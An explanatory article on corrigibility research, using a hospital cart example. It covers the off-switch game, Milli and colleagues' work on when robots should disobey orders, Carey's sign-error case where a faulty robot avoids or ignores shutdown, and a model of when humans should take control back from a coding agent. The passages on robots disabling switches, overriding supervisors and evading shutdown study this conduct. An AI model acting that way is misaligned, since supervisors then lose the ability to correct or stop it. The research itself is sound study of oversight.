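The robot's certainty matters as much as the person's judgement. Suppose the cart's software estimates an average value of 2 for an action, with normally distributed uncertainty. Deferring to a perfect supervisor adds about 3.1 if the standard deviation is 10, but less than 0.01 if it is 1, because the action is then almost certainly good. Even a very short wait would outweigh that smaller benefit.

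Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer could make the robot defer more by programming it to be less certain than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then produce less value. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it then often proposed the wrong one.

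The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what an action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if such ways exist, the robot may gain by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, and at each step the AI either acts or asks. In this version, the AI's reason to ask comes from rewards it learns rather than uncertainty a designer built in.

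### Inferring what the supervisor wants

In the off-switch game, a person can only allow or stop the robot's action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the person gives orders, and the robot decides whether to follow each one.

In their model, every action has measurable features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The person knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders. For the hospital cart, the features of a route might be its length and how much it disturbs patients. If Lee has chosen the quiet corridor nine times and then orders the cart down the noisy one at the end of a long shift, the software may infer that she slipped and send the cart down the quiet corridor.

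Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as how much more reward, on average, a robot gets than it would by following every order. A robot can only gain this advantage by sometimes disobeying. They prove that if the robot's model is correct, always choosing the best action given its current knowledge never does worse on average than obeying, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. In the long run, such a robot follows only optimal orders.

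The less rational the supervisor is, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement. But her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants, so the gain takes longer to appear.

A robot sometimes can't be sure what a person wants even if the person never errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases where one action fits several goals. Suppose Lee either wants to avoid noise, which requires taking the left corridor, or doesn't care and picks left or right at random. If both possibilities are equally likely at first and she orders the cart to go left, the probability that she wants to avoid noise rises only to two-thirds.

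### When the robot's model is wrong

Lee may have ordered the noisy corridor because the floor in the quiet one was wet. If the cart's software has no feature for wet floors, it will treat a good order as a mistake. In simulations with ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than robots that obeyed every order. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

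The robot's behavior also depends on how its software estimates the weights. Maximum likelihood, a simple method, chooses the weights that make the person's orders most probable and ignores any prior belief about the weights. A robot that uses this method has two properties that the theoretically optimal robot lacks. Milli and colleagues prove that it follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It also behaves the same if the designer has misjudged how rational the person is, because that error scales all the weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

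The first property provides a test for missing features. Suppose three routes are 100, 200 and 300 metres long and have one, two and three bumps. Lee orders the middle one. No weighting of length and bumps makes the middle route better than both of the others, so she probably cares about something the software doesn't represent.

Milli and colleagues' robot obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in their experiment. Its software checks how many of these orders it could have explained, taking each one separately. Unless it can explain nearly all of them, the robot keeps obeying. When its model was missing features, this robot did better than one without the test, and when the model was correct, it did just as well. The orders came from simulated people who erred exactly as the model assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test would work with real people.

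### Carey's sign error

Some faults pass such tests. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) replied to both papers with examples in which a software error removes the robot's reason to defer. A "corrigible" AI system is one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", according to a definition quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

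In Carey's main example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows what the risky action is worth, but the robot doesn't. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the software calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are greater than the safe action's value, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

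As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. She gains at most 2 in each of the other 95%, an average gain of 1.9 across all cases, so she loses overall even if she gives the best possible orders. An off switch doesn't help if the robot's software decides whether to respond to it, because the faulty calculation makes shutting down look like a loss.

The supervisor can get a better result if designers program the robot to shut down on command, regardless of its calculations. She orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. This yields 1 when the software is correct and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

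Even this fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey considers two remedies:

- Designers could give the robot a large reward for shutting down. But then it shuts down even when its software is correct, and does nothing useful.
- They could give it the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

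The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume the robot assigns correct probabilities to what the person wants. A robot with a sign error can learn everything about her and still choose the wrong action.

Carey also describes a fault that the trial period can't detect. Suppose the cart's software treats "stop" and "slow down" as the same command and always carries it out by slowing down. Whenever Lee orders a stop, the software predicts her order correctly, so the cart passes the test but afterward only slows down when she tells it to stop.

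Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the software is badly wrong. The rest of the robot should also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks that a robot that learns what people value could meet these conditions, but doesn't show how to build one.

### Obedience or judgement

A robot that gives less weight to a fallible supervisor's instructions performs better on average if its model is right, but obedience limits the damage if the model is wrong. The right balance depends on how likely the model is to be wrong.

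Suppose the cart's software estimates a 0.9 probability that an action is good, and Lee is wrong 20% of the time. A good action is again worth +10 and a bad one −10, and waiting carries no penalty.

| | Acting alone | Deferring to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 8 | 7 |
| The model is wrong, and the real probability is 0.2 | −6 | 0 |

A robot that acts alone gains 1 if the model is right and loses 6 if it is wrong, so deferring to Lee is better if the model is wrong more than one time in seven. Lee protects less well against the model's errors if the same problem misleads her. Suppose fog obscures the picture and she is wrong in 40% of the cases where the model is wrong. Deferring then yields −2 on average in the cases where the model is wrong, and is better only if the model is wrong more than one time in five.

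Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reply that the robot's calculations should include the chance that its model is wrong. A robot that included it would defer to its supervisor without being forced to. Carey answers that such a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real software relies on approximations, any of which may contain a mistake. The dispute is therefore mostly about how completely engineers can represent their own possible errors. Carey's case is stronger for software as complicated as a robot's, because an off switch is meant for faults that nobody anticipated.

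The two positions are fairly close in practice. Milli and colleagues hope that robots will eventually judge which orders to follow, but want them to err on the side of obedience for now. Carey's argument is about shutdown commands and doesn't require a robot to follow every order.

A designer can treat orders differently according to how much harm a mistake could do. A cart that wrongly obeys an order to stop usually loses a few minutes, so the stop command should work whatever the software calculates. An order to proceed despite a possible hazard needs more checking. A Waymo car, for example, passed a school bus after a supervisor gave it a wrong answer. But a stopped robotaxi can also do harm by blocking an ambulance. A shutdown module that also finds a safe place to park would avoid this, but it would be larger and harder to verify.

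### When to take control and when to return it

Beyond single orders, a supervisor may also have to decide who should run a task for the next hour. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) develop a rule for this decision in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* Their running example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, rather than a robot. In one recorded session, the agent tried to open a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found the correct location. Later it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing.

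Their model assumes that errors come in clusters:

current error rate = a constant baseline + a contribution from each past error, which fades with time

Similarly, if the hospital cart hits a bed and its estimate of its own position shifts, it is more likely to hit something else until it corrects the estimate.

The task runs in one of two modes. In the first, a person directs the work and chooses how carefully to check it. More checking weakens the effect of past errors but costs more. In the second, the AI works alone at a lower operating cost. Each handover also costs a fee. With the values in the simulation, the best rate of switching to the other mode is

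(expected future value in the other mode − expected future value in the current mode − 0.2) ÷ 0.3

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. The 0.2 is the handover fee. If the other mode is better by 0.5, the rate is 1, which means an average wait of one time unit in a task that lasts eight. If it is better by 1.4 or more, the average wait falls to a quarter of a unit. If it is better by 0.2 or less, no switch takes place.

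Because the handover penalty applies in both directions, whoever has control keeps it when the modes are about equally good. A supervisor who has just freed the cart may therefore do better to stay in control for a while, because the risk of another error is still high and handing over too soon could lead to two more handovers, each with its own penalty.

The formula requires exact knowledge of the error rates and their effects, which a real supervisor doesn't have. Yan and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a program that decides from the record of past errors. In simulation, it scored −93.6 when the AI started in control, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping her there. (The scores are negative because costs exceed benefits in this simulation.)

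The right amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the share of time under human control when the AI started in control.

| Change from the standard simulation | Time under human control |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Past errors have half the effect | 1% |
| Past errors have 1.5 times the effect | 74% |
| The person's fixed cost is 25% lower | 76% |
| The person's fixed cost is 25% higher | 14% |

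A designer who misjudges the person's fixed cost by a quarter could therefore supervise far too much or far too little.

Yan and colleagues tested part of the model on real records. In 78 coding sessions set aside for testing, past errors helped predict when the next ones would occur. This supports the idea that errors cluster, though the sessions contained only 52 errors. The simulation assumes that a person's checking breaks up the clusters, which this test doesn't show.

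The model also assumes that the person is more reliable than the robot and learns of each error as soon as it occurs. Supervisors in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment often failed to notice problems, and Yan and colleagues say that delays in noticing errors would let them accumulate and might make longer periods of supervision worthwhile. Their rule could help decide who should drive the hospital cart for the next half-hour, but it sets only how soon a switch is likely, so it can't replace an emergency stop, such as braking for a patient.
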